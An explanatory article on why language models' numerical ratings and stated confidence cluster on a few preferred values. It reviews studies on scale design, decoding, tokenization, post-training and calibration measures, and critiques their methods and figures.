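# Why language models' numerical ratings cluster at a few preferred values, and what this shows about their internal representations

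## How a language model produces a rating

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is, and it writes an answer by choosing one small piece at a time. Researchers and companies now have these models grade essays, place news sentences on a left–right scale, or attach a percentage to their own answers, and they use the number the model writes as the measurement. On a scale from 0 to 100, many models use only a handful of the 101 available numbers. This concentration of answers on a few values is called clustering, and a number that a model gives far more often than the neighbouring numbers is called a preferred value.

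Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found a clear case when they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as a judge model, a language model that scores texts. It graded 2,284 answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and general conversation, and the researchers changed only the scale between runs. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score in 78.9 percent of cases, which may simply mean that most of the answers were good. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, in 58.5 percent of cases, rather than the maximum of 7.2. When converted to a hundred-point scale, the most common score for the same answers fell from 100 to 80.

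A model that writes only a few different scores may represent only a few levels of quality internally, or it may represent finer differences that are lost before it writes the number. Neither the scores nor the accompanying prose can show which is true. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps, and all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Because the model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, the study concludes that its use of the scale collapsed but its reasoning did not. That is a reasonable guess, but 15 scores are a small sample, and a fluent justification does not prove that the model represented a finer grade internally.

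### From the prompt to the number

Suppose a user pastes an essay into a model and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The network first computes activations from the prompt. It then converts them into an output distribution, which assigns a probability to everything it could write next. Finally, a decoding rule uses that distribution to pick the number the user sees.

The text enters the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They are decimals, and the arithmetic doesn't restrict them to a few values, so a slightly better essay can shift them slightly.

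*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the next step in formulas. The network takes the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt, multiplies them by a table of learned weights and adds a constant for each token. Every token in the vocabulary thereby receives a raw score, its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

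Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network that widens or narrows the gaps between logits before exponentiation.

Suppose that only three ratings are serious candidates for the essay, that each is a single token, and that 80 has a logit of 2.6, 85 a logit of 3.0 and 90 a logit of 1.0. The formula then gives these probabilities, in percent and rounded:

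| Temperature | 80 | 85 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 37.1 | 55.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 37.4 | 45.7 | 16.8 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, every token becomes equally likely at very high temperatures. Near zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), high temperatures flatten the distribution because they shrink the differences between the logits.

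Greedy decoding always writes the most probable token, so the user gets 85 however often the request is repeated. The 37 percent on 80 has no effect on the answer. If the logits of 80 and 90 were swapped for a second, better essay, greedy decoding would still write 85, even though the model's internal assessments of the two essays differ. An average of the three ratings weighted by their probabilities would separate the essays, at about 83.5 and 86.5, but greedy decoding does not output that average.

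Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) contrasts this with greedy decoding, which puts all the probability on one token, while sampling leaves several tokens possible. At temperature 1, the first essay would get an 80 in about 37 runs out of 100 and the second in seven or eight, so someone would have to repeat the request many times to recover the difference.

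Experimenters do not always control this step. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, scored texts with five recent models and left the two proprietary ones at their default temperature, because Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite ignores custom values and OpenAI instructs users to omit the setting when its models reason before answering. When a model reasons first, the distribution over scores depends on the reasoning it has written as well as on the essay. If that reasoning already contains the words "around 85", the score is largely settled before the last step.

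A number may be one token or several, depending on the model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models and early Llama models split numbers into single digits, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also works digit by digit. A model that splits numbers into digits writes 85 in two steps, so the probability of 85 is the probability of "8" times the probability of "5" after "8".

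When a model writes a rating one digit at a time, greedy decoding can miss the most probable rating. For example, a model might give 95 a probability of 40 percent, 85 a probability of 24 percent, and 82 and 88 a probability of 18 percent each. The first digit is then 8 with a probability of 60 percent, so greedy decoding writes "8" and then "5", even though 95 is more probable than 85. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, avoided this problem by asking models for ratings from 0 to 9, which take only one digit.

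### Training, probes and steering

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, mostly written by people. *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Vassar College, describes the fundamental intuition behind this method as the idea that text contains knowledge. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example conversations, human preferences between competing answers, and rewards for the answers developers want. Both stages change the network's weights, so both can change how the model distributes probability over numbers. The natural way to separate their effects is to compare a base model with its post-trained version.

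Researchers train probes, which are simple and usually linear functions, to read properties from a model's activations. To build a probe for sad versus happy, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions twice, once told to be sad and once told to be happy. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, after some rescaling, is a direction in activation space. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each entry of the text's activations by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products. Texts further along the direction get higher scores, and a score can take any value.

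A successful probe shows that an observer can read the property from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. If steering towards "happy" raises the model's rating of its own happiness, something along that direction influences the rating.

### Measuring the clustering

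*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of the confidence that models state in their answers, reports five measures side by side. In an invented example to illustrate them, a model rates 80 essays from 0 to 100. It gives forty essays a score of 85, twenty a score of 90, ten a score of 80 and ten a score of 72.

The model gave its most common rating to 50 percent of the essays. By comparison, GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42.1 percent of questions in Dai and Wang's experiment. The three most common ratings cover 87.5 percent of the essays, and the model used four of the 101 possible values. It shows a round-number preference, meaning that it chooses round numbers more often than an even spread would produce: multiples of five make up 87.5 percent of its ratings, against about 21 percent for a rater that used all 101 numbers equally often.

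Entropy combines the shares of all the values into one figure. Each share p contributes p times the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, and the sum is in bits:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits

A rater that used all 101 values equally often would have an entropy of 6.66 bits, and one that always gave the same number would have an entropy of 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy here gives about 3.4, so the ratings are as varied as those of a rater that spread its answers evenly over three or four numbers.

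Each of these measures has a limitation. A single stray answer raises the count of distinct values by one, and the count tends to grow with the number of texts. The share of multiples of five misses preferred values that are not round, such as the 72 in the example, or the 4.6 that GPT-5-mini gave in 32.9 percent of cases when Kim and colleagues set the scale at 3.7 to 4.7. Entropy does not account for the distance between values, so four neighbouring numbers get the same result as four numbers spread across the whole scale.

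More seriously, the measures leave out the texts being rated. If forty essays are equally good, forty identical marks are correct. Instructions can also make scores cluster. Jo and colleagues plotted the cumulative share of scores, which jumps wherever scores cluster, and found jumps at the midpoint of the scale and at whole numbers. But in their prompts for political texts, they instructed the models to use the midpoint or the band around it when the evidence was unclear, and half of their scales allowed only whole numbers. Some of those jumps therefore result from the instructions and the scales. Changing the scale while keeping the texts fixed, as Kim and colleagues did, is a better test, because if scores still cluster at 7.0 when the maximum is 7.2, the essays are unlikely to explain it.

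### What "discrete" can mean

The question about internal levels is easy to muddle, because "discrete" describes several separate things.

A language model's rating is discrete because the model selects its output from a finite vocabulary. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 allows only 101 answers. Discreteness is common to every model and prompt, but it cannot explain why a model uses four of those answers instead of ninety.

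An internal variable could also take only a few values. A network that sorted essays into "fail", "pass" and "excellent" and kept no finer distinction would have a discrete internal representation in the strict sense, and no decoding rule could recover more than three levels of quality from it. A graded internal representation instead varies smoothly over a range.

In an intermediate case, activations can vary smoothly but gather in separated groups, with few texts in the gaps. A milder form of this appears when models read numerals. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the activations for different numbers in six models of up to about nine billion parameters. The distances grew with the ratio between the numbers, as on a smooth scale, but there were extra jumps between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, where the numerals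 gain a digit. No comparable jump appeared at the control points, 15 and 150. This shows that smooth variation and sharp boundaries can coexist in the same activations, though the paper is a single-author preprint on small models, and it concerns numbers that a model reads, not judgments that it makes.

Finally, a network might encode the numeral digit by digit, representing 85 as an 8 and a 5 instead of as a magnitude slightly above 84. The code for the answer would then be discrete, but the judgment behind it could still be graded, because a network can convert a continuous estimate of quality into separate digits.

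The clustering has four proposed explanations, and more than one could be true of the same model. First, the model's output distribution may reflect human habits with numbers in the pretraining text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) expects number tokens in that text to be very unevenly distributed, and *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) calls it an open question how models inherit a bias towards round numbers from human writing. Second, post-training may narrow a broad distribution until a few standard answers hold most of the probability. Third, decoding may discard variety that the distribution still contains. Fourth, the network's internal states may themselves have only a few levels, in which case the written numbers reflect them accurately.

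## Grading text from 1 to 100

Stureborg and colleagues gave an early demonstration of clustering on a hundred-point scale in 2024. They used 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so their figures are now dated. The models rated texts from SummEval, a public collection with 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. Human experts had already rated every summary for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In the prompt, the researchers defined one of these qualities and told the model to be critical and to match the experts' ratings. The model had to write its score before its reasons, so the reasons cannot have determined the score.

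In 64,000 ratings from 1 to 100, the scores peaked at 60, 70, 80 and 90, with further peaks at 75, 85 and 95. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and almost none between 1 and 60. The high scores could mean that the summaries were good, but that wouldn't explain the gaps between peaks unless the summaries' quality happened to rise in steps matching the multiples of five. Stureborg and colleagues point out that academic grading also rarely uses marks below 60.

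They then compared this scale with coarser ones, using Kendall's tau to measure how closely GPT-4's ranking of the summaries matched the experts'. Tau is based on whether the model and the experts put each pair of summaries in the same order. A value of 1 means identical orders, and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average tau over the four qualities, for one answer at temperature 0 and for the mean of ten answers at temperature 1.

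| Scale | Possible values | One answer | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 13 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of about a third | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 agreed best with the experts on a ten-point scale. On a hundred-point scale, it did slightly better on coherence but much worse on relevance, where tau fell from 0.462 to 0.339. The first row is more relevant to the question of internal levels, because averaging ten answers on the five-point scale raised tau from 0.339 to 0.397. The variation between repeated answers therefore contained some information about quality that a single answer did not contain. This fits the idea that decoding discards distinctions, at least on a very coarse scale.

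### Preferred values differ between tasks

In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, collected grades from 1 to 100 for 1,000 student essays. Multiples of five dominated again, but the most common grade was 65, and the researchers report the same result for all the datasets and metrics they tried. A simple preference for round numbers would have made 70 and 80 more common than 65. The researchers give no human grades for the essays, so grades in the sixties might reflect mediocre essays, but that would hardly explain why 65 was more common than 64 and 66.

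In the same paper, Shaikh and colleagues also found an effect of round numbers in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o mini to choose between two stocks after telling it how often one of them made a loss. The probability of choosing that stock should have fallen steadily as the percentage rose from 0 to 100, but it had prominent peaks at multiples of ten. The model answered with a letter, so a habit of writing round numbers cannot have caused the peaks. They picked this prompt because the pattern was visible in it, so the result doesn't show how common the effect is.

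Short scales have preferred values too. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that one judge model favors 4. Reordering the rubric or changing the score identifiers did not fundamentally alter the judge models' score distributions, except in the small Qwen3-8B. If a tendency persists when the identifiers change, it is probably tied more to a level such as "good but not perfect" than to the digit 4.

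*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) offers more direct evidence that the rating a model gives most often is not always the number it favours when asked for a random one. The method is to ask models for random numbers, measure which ones they favour, and correct their ratings accordingly. In one task with a top score of 4, higher reference scores were more common, yet all the judge models except one gave most samples a 3. The models had shown only a weak preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

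Ratings can also tend towards the middle of the scale, as in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring. On a long scale, models seem to choose mainly among round numbers, while the task and the meaning of the levels influence which one they choose.

### Changing the scale

Jo and colleagues varied the scale more systematically. They had five models, all from 2026, score 1,700 sentences of US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The models scored each text on 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Half the scales were continuous (decimals allowed) and half were ordinal (whole numbers only). Half were signed, with 0 in the middle, such as −5 to +5, and half had no negative numbers, such as 0 to 10. The researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 1 and compared scales that differed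 in only one respect.

Switching between continuous and ordinal scales moved a score by 0.098 on average, about a tenth of the scale. Changing the number of points had the same average effect, and adding or removing negative numbers moved scores by 0.085. Each kind of change moved roughly one text in five to a different third of the scale (low, middle or high).

Some of the difference between decimal and whole-number scores is unavoidable. A three-point ordinal scale has only the positions 0, 0.5 and 1. If the decimal scores were evenly spread, rounding them to these positions would move them by 0.125 on average, and the measured shift was 0.146. But on a 21-point scale, rounding would move them by only 0.0125, and the measured shift was 0.078, six times as much, so the whole-number scores were evidently not just rounded decimals.

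Random variation between runs may explain part of that excess, since the three open models sampled at a temperature of 1. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) controls for this in a similar experiment by comparing the disagreement that results from reversing a scale's direction with the disagreement between repeated runs on an unchanged scale.

Negative numbers had their largest effect on toxicity ratings. The models put 47 to 52 percent of comments in the top third of continuous signed scales, compared with 12 to 22 percent on continuous scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the instructions put "not toxic" at −5, which would leave only the upper half of the scale for toxic comments. The numbers on a scale affect people's ratings too. In a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, which the paper cites,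 respondents used the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

A detailed rubric made almost no difference, which favours the explanation that the shifts come from how a model maps a judgment onto numbers. The researchers had reasoned that a rubric should help if vague criteria were the cause.

Longer reasoning helped only slightly. Jo and colleagues reran the three open models at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the average shift between scales fell by 0.009 when the scales differed in using decimals or whole numbers, by 0.006 when they differed in the number of points, and by 0.016 when they differed in using negative numbers. In one of the models, Qwen3.8 27B, changing the number of points moved 22.0 percent of texts into a different third at the highest level, up from 19.1 percent at the lowest. These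 figures measure shifts between scales, so they don't show whether a model that reasons longer also spreads its scores over more numbers.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score 5,497 items from six test collections on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Every scale allowed fractions, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as well as 74 out of 100. If a model made one estimate for each item and converted it to each scale, its three scores would agree almost perfectly.

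The intraclass correlation measures this agreement and reaches 1 when the rescaled scores are identical. Averaged over the models, it was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.949 for toxicity, but only 0.740 for open-ended answers to general questions. On those answers, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.868 and the much smaller Mistral 7B only 0.479. The stretching account therefore works fairly well when the criterion is clear. When the criterion is vague, either the estimate or its conversion into a number is unstable, and the agreement figures don't show which.

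Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. The average human and average model scores agreed best from 0 to 5 (0.853), slightly less from 0 to 100 (0.840) and least from 0 to 10 (0.805), the scale that had worked best for GPT-4 in 2024. The two results are not strictly comparable, because tau measures only agreement on the order of the texts, whereas the intraclass correlation also falls when a rater's scores are all too high. The best scale also varied with the material, with 0 to 100 working best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for open-ended answers. Li and colleagues tried four temperatures between 0.1 and 1 with two of the models and found the order of the scales fairly stable, so sampling noise probably does not explain that order.

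### Changing the instructions

Adding a few words to the prompt about which scores are allowed can break up a cluster. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 27B rated 2,780 health and life-science articles from their titles and abstracts, using the four quality levels of the UK's national research assessment. When the prompt listed only these levels, a typical run gave 2,643 articles a 3, 102 a 2 and 35 a 4. When the prompt also allowed "a value between", a run produced 17 different scores. The entropy of the scores, calculated from the published counts, rose from 0.32 to 2.62 bits.

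The new scores also clustered. Gemma gave 832 articles a 2.7, 818 a 3 and 460 a 3.2. The roundest fractions were rare, with only nine articles getting 2.5 and none getting 3.5.

A model with three internal levels could also produce 17 scores by adding noise, so the extra values need to be checked against an outside standard. The study ran each prompt ten times and correlated the average scores with one expert's ratings. The correlation was 0.348 for the prompts that listed the four levels and 0.377 for those that allowed values in between. The gain was small, so the added variety contained some information, but a good deal of it was noise. Repeating the prompt changed 29.3 percent of the finer scores, compared with 3.1 percent of the whole-number scores.

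Other models rarely gave fractional scores, even when the prompt allowed them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote at most 28 for each prompt that included the words "or a fraction", and its scores correlated less with the expert's when the prompt encouraged fractions. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote no fractional overall scores, and the four that appear among its 161,240 results were averages that the researchers' software had calculated.

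A much stronger instruction failed in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60 percent got the middle rating. The researchers then defined the five ratings as fifths of the group and told the model to give a 1 to anyone in the worst 20 percent. It gave a 1 to 0.2 percent, or one person instead of about a hundred, and a 2 to another 3.4 percent. When the model rated the executives in groups of five, the share of 1s rose to 0.8 percent.

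Uncertainty could justify part of this. A rater who knows little about an executive has good reason to stay near the middle and avoid both ends of the scale equally, but GPT-5-mini used the top ratings freely.

The same model used the whole scale on other material. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five set levels of quality and had a separate instance rate them. When it rated the applications in groups of five, with the ratings again defined as fifths, it put about 20 percent in each category, so it was able to give a 1.

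In a third experiment, the model rated people who had typed out hard-to-read words. It saw each worker's result on one page of ten words, along with the average and spread for all workers, and had to estimate the worker's percentage over ten pages. Its ratings from 0 to 100 closely followed a straight line:

rating ≈ 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker with three correct words out of ten would get about 36, roughly halfway between the observed 30 and the general average of 42.5, which is sensible because a single page is weak evidence. The line accounts for 99.4 percent of the variation in the ratings. A page could show only 11 different results, so we can infer little from this experiment about how many numbers the model would use for richer material. But GPT-5-mini can produce ratings that closely track the evidence when it has a defined quantity to estimate.

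### The explanation from human text

People round too, a habit for which Stureborg and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Coupland. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, found that how much people round depends heavily on how they give their answers. In two experiments, 1,805 people in Japan estimated the number of dots in a picture or answered questions such as how high Mont Blanc is. One group wrote a number, and six other groups marked a position on a line.

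People who wrote numbers chose a round one for about half of the questions. On the dot task, "round" meant a multiple of 100 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In the groups that marked a line, the typical participant landed on a round number once or never. All the groups saw the same questions, so much of the rounding apparently happens when people turn an estimate into digits. However, an imprecise click on the line can land on 183 even when the person's judgment wasn't that precise.

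Pretraining text contains ratings that people have already rounded. If teachers and reviewers write 85 and 90 far more often than 87, a model learns to give 85 and 90 more probability after the word "Score" and so tends to choose them, even if it represents the essay's quality more finely.

The same reasoning could explain why models rarely use the lower half of the scale. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that text about leaders and performance tends to be positive and to avoid very harsh verdicts, and that models rely on this tendency when they lack an objective standard. Their typing experiment fits this suggestion, because the leniency disappeared once the model was given a clear standard and the other workers' results. But the explanation is flexible enough to fit both 90 for summaries and 65 for essays, by assuming that the two scores come from different human texts, and it doesn't obviously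 explain Gemma's preference for 2.7 over 2.5.

For a proper test, researchers could predict the preferred values by counting how often each number appears as a score in a training corpus, separately for essay marks, film reviews and staff appraisals. They could then compare the counts with a model's probabilities on the same tasks. None of the grading studies above makes that comparison.

If the clustering comes from pretraining, it should appear before post-training. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four base models of seven or eight billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models rated translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9. The translation and grammar scores were more varied before post-training and concentrated around 8 after it. Sato and colleagues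 conclude that post-training causes the bias, but note that the base models may have looked unbiased because they followed instructions poorly and gave partly random scores.

Their figures are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. They measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high when most scores form one narrow peak and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons for grammar corrections, but in only 15 of the 28 for translations. For Gemma on English–German translations, it rose from 0.27 to 128.17. Kurtosis is low when a model splits its answers between two numbers, so it can miss that kind of clustering.

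The averaging is a bigger problem for testing the pretraining explanation. Each final score was the mean of ten answers, so a base model that answered only 5 or 8 could get means such as 6.2 and 6.8 and appear varied. The scale also ran from 0 to 9, with no multiples of ten apart from 0, so the experiment cannot test whether a base model prefers 80 to 81. The experiment is good evidence that post-training can sharpen a preference for 8, but it doesn't show that base models lack preferred values.

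A better test would record single answers from base models on a scale from 1 to 100. These models would probably need a few worked examples to keep to the format, and the scores in those examples could influence the result. Stureborg and colleagues found that earlier scores can strongly influence later ones. When GPT-4 rated several qualities in one answer, its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts. Reading the base model's output probabilities for each number before it writes any score would at least avoid the influence of its own earlier ratings.

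## Stating confidence from 0 to 100

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It is easier to check than an essay score because the answer is either right or wrong, while nobody can prove that an essay deserves 85 rather than 87. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about 950 of every thousand answers it rates at 95 are right.

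People ask models to state their confidence partly because many widely used models don't give users access to their token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also found that in models trained with human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated confidence was often better calibrated than those probabilities. But *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly stated a confidence between 80 and 100 percent and were overconfident.

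Dai and Wang's *Beyond 0–100*, which first appeared as *Rescaling Confidence*, examines which numbers models choose within that band. Its six main models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects; 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Using greedy decoding, the models answered each question and then rated their confidence as an integer from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). In pilot runs that didn't ask for an integer, about 8 percent of the responses contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

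| Model | Most common value | Three most common values | Different values used | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% |

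The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and three numbers made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of their answers. When models grade texts, the preferred value changes with the task, but when they state confidence, it seems to depend on the model. GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of the MMLU questions and only 74 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, yet its most common confidence rating was 95 on both. Each of the other five models also had the same most common rating across all three sets.

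A model that knows most of the answers should usually be confident, so some concentration near the top is reasonable. This doesn't justify Gemini's use of 100, because only 79 percent of the answers it rated 100, meaning "absolute certainty", were right, compared with 78 percent of its answers overall. A user who sees a 100 from Gemini therefore learns almost nothing about whether that answer is right.

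### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model could use only a few numbers and still give the higher ones to its right answers. A user could then accept the confident answers and check the rest. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which takes confidence from token probabilities instead of stated numbers, found that models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy when they abstained on half of the questions (rank correlation 0.80).

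To measure the separation, Dai and Wang borrow a quantity called meta-d′ from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory pictures the two kinds of case as overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

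The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. For confidence, a hit is high confidence in a right answer and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. A model with high confidence in 80 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones would score 0.84 by this formula. A model that had high confidence equally often in both would score 0.

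Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, one that loses no information between answering a question and rating its confidence, would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings contain all the information the answers were based on, and 0 means that they contain none about whether the answers are right. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratio ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2.

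In the standard method, d′ comes from the answers, and only meta-d′ comes from the confidence ratings. Dai and Wang compute both from confidence, after splitting it into "high" and "low" at 90 percent of the scale (or, alternatively, 95 percent). Their ratio of the two therefore differs from the one psychologists report for people, and it depends on the cutoff.

Several of the paper's figures also contradict each other. The reported entropies do not match the reported shares. For GPT-5.2, the top value has a share of 42.1 percent and the top three together have 85.3 percent, so the entropy must be at least about 1.85 bits, but the paper reports 1.42. The 85.3 percent is also higher than any sensible average of the shares for the three question sets, which are 83.2, 85.8 and 81.5 percent.

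A larger discrepancy concerns AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The paper gives 0.79 for Gemini. But if 68.4 percent of Gemini's answers have a confidence of 100 and 79 percent of those are right, the ties limit the AUROC to at most about 0.6. The materials listed with the paper don't include the models' raw answers, so readers can't trace the errors. Such errors probably don't account for the large effects below, but they could account for differences of a few hundredths.

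### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang first changed the number of steps, using scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The 0–20 scale gave the best ratio for all six models. For GPT-5.2, the ratio was 0.84 on 0–5, 0.90 on 0–10, 0.95 on 0–20, 0.91 on 0–50 and 0.92 on 0–100. The models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the questions did not become easier or harder. Dai and Wang suggest that the 0–20 scale has fewer round numbers for the models to favor but still has enough steps to express doubt.

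The cutoff for "high" confidence weakens the comparison with the shorter scales. It is set at more than 90 percent of the scale, so only the top value qualifies on 0–5 and 0–10, while both 19 and 20 qualify on 0–20. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer, because 19 and 20 correspond to 95 and 100, the two round numbers that qualify on the longer scale. The advantage in that comparison is small, with GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rising by 0.08 (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14).

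Llama 4 Scout's ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rose from 0.76 to 0.83, mostly because d′ fell. Its meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55, so its d′ must have fallen from about 2.00 to 1.87. Since Scout answered the questions equally well on both scales, a d′ based on its answers should have stayed about the same.

The gain in calibration is also smaller than it looks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's error on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. When most answers share two or three values, changing the bins can affect the measured error more than changing the scale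 does.

The 21 points of the shorter scale correspond to the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that converted its usual 90, 95 and 100 would write 18, 19 and 20. But on MMLU, 61.3 percent of GPT-5.2's answers on the shorter scale were multiples of five (0, 5, 10, 15 or 20). That is probably too many for conversion alone, which suggests that the model prefers certain written numbers as well as certain positions on the scale.

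#### Raising the lower bound

In another set of runs, the top of the scale stayed at 100 while the bottom rose to 20, 40 and then 60, with the lowest number always labelled "no confidence at all". Raising the bottom to 20 made little difference. When it was raised to 60, the ratio fell for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.78 to 0.55 for Qwen3-235B.

Dai and Wang also measured how much of the scale the middle 90 percent of a model's answers covered. GPT-5.2's covered 12.4 percent of the scale from 0 to 100, or about 12 points, but only 7.2 percent of the scale from 60 to 100, or about three points. On the second scale, they would have covered about 12 points if the model had kept its usual answers, and about five if it had rescaled them in proportion. GPT-5.2 evidently responded to the new lower bound, but by crowding its answers closer to 100.

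Part of the fall in the ratio may come from the cutoff for high confidence, which is 90 percent of the way up each scale. On the scale from 60 to 100 the cutoff is 96, so an answer of 95 no longer counts as high confidence, although it does on the other three scales. This matters for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, whose most common answer was 95. The cutoff can't explain the whole fall, because GPT-5.2's ratio had already dropped to 0.81 with a lower bound of 40.

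#### Irregular ranges

The most informative runs used ranges with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. If models favoured round numbers only because a range of 0–100 is easily divided into tens, they should stop doing so when the range is irregular. The table shows the share of answers that were multiples of five. If the answers were spread evenly, this share would be about 20 percent in every row.

| Range | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-30B |
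|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% | 96.5% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| 0–97 | 89.1% | 93.8% | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| 0–73 | 76.8% | 82.4% | 71.2% | 82.6% |
| 7–79 | 74.5% | 80.8% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| 14–86 | 72.1% | 79.6% | 68.5% | 80.1% |
| 3–38 | 58.3% | 65.2% | 59.4% | 68.4% |

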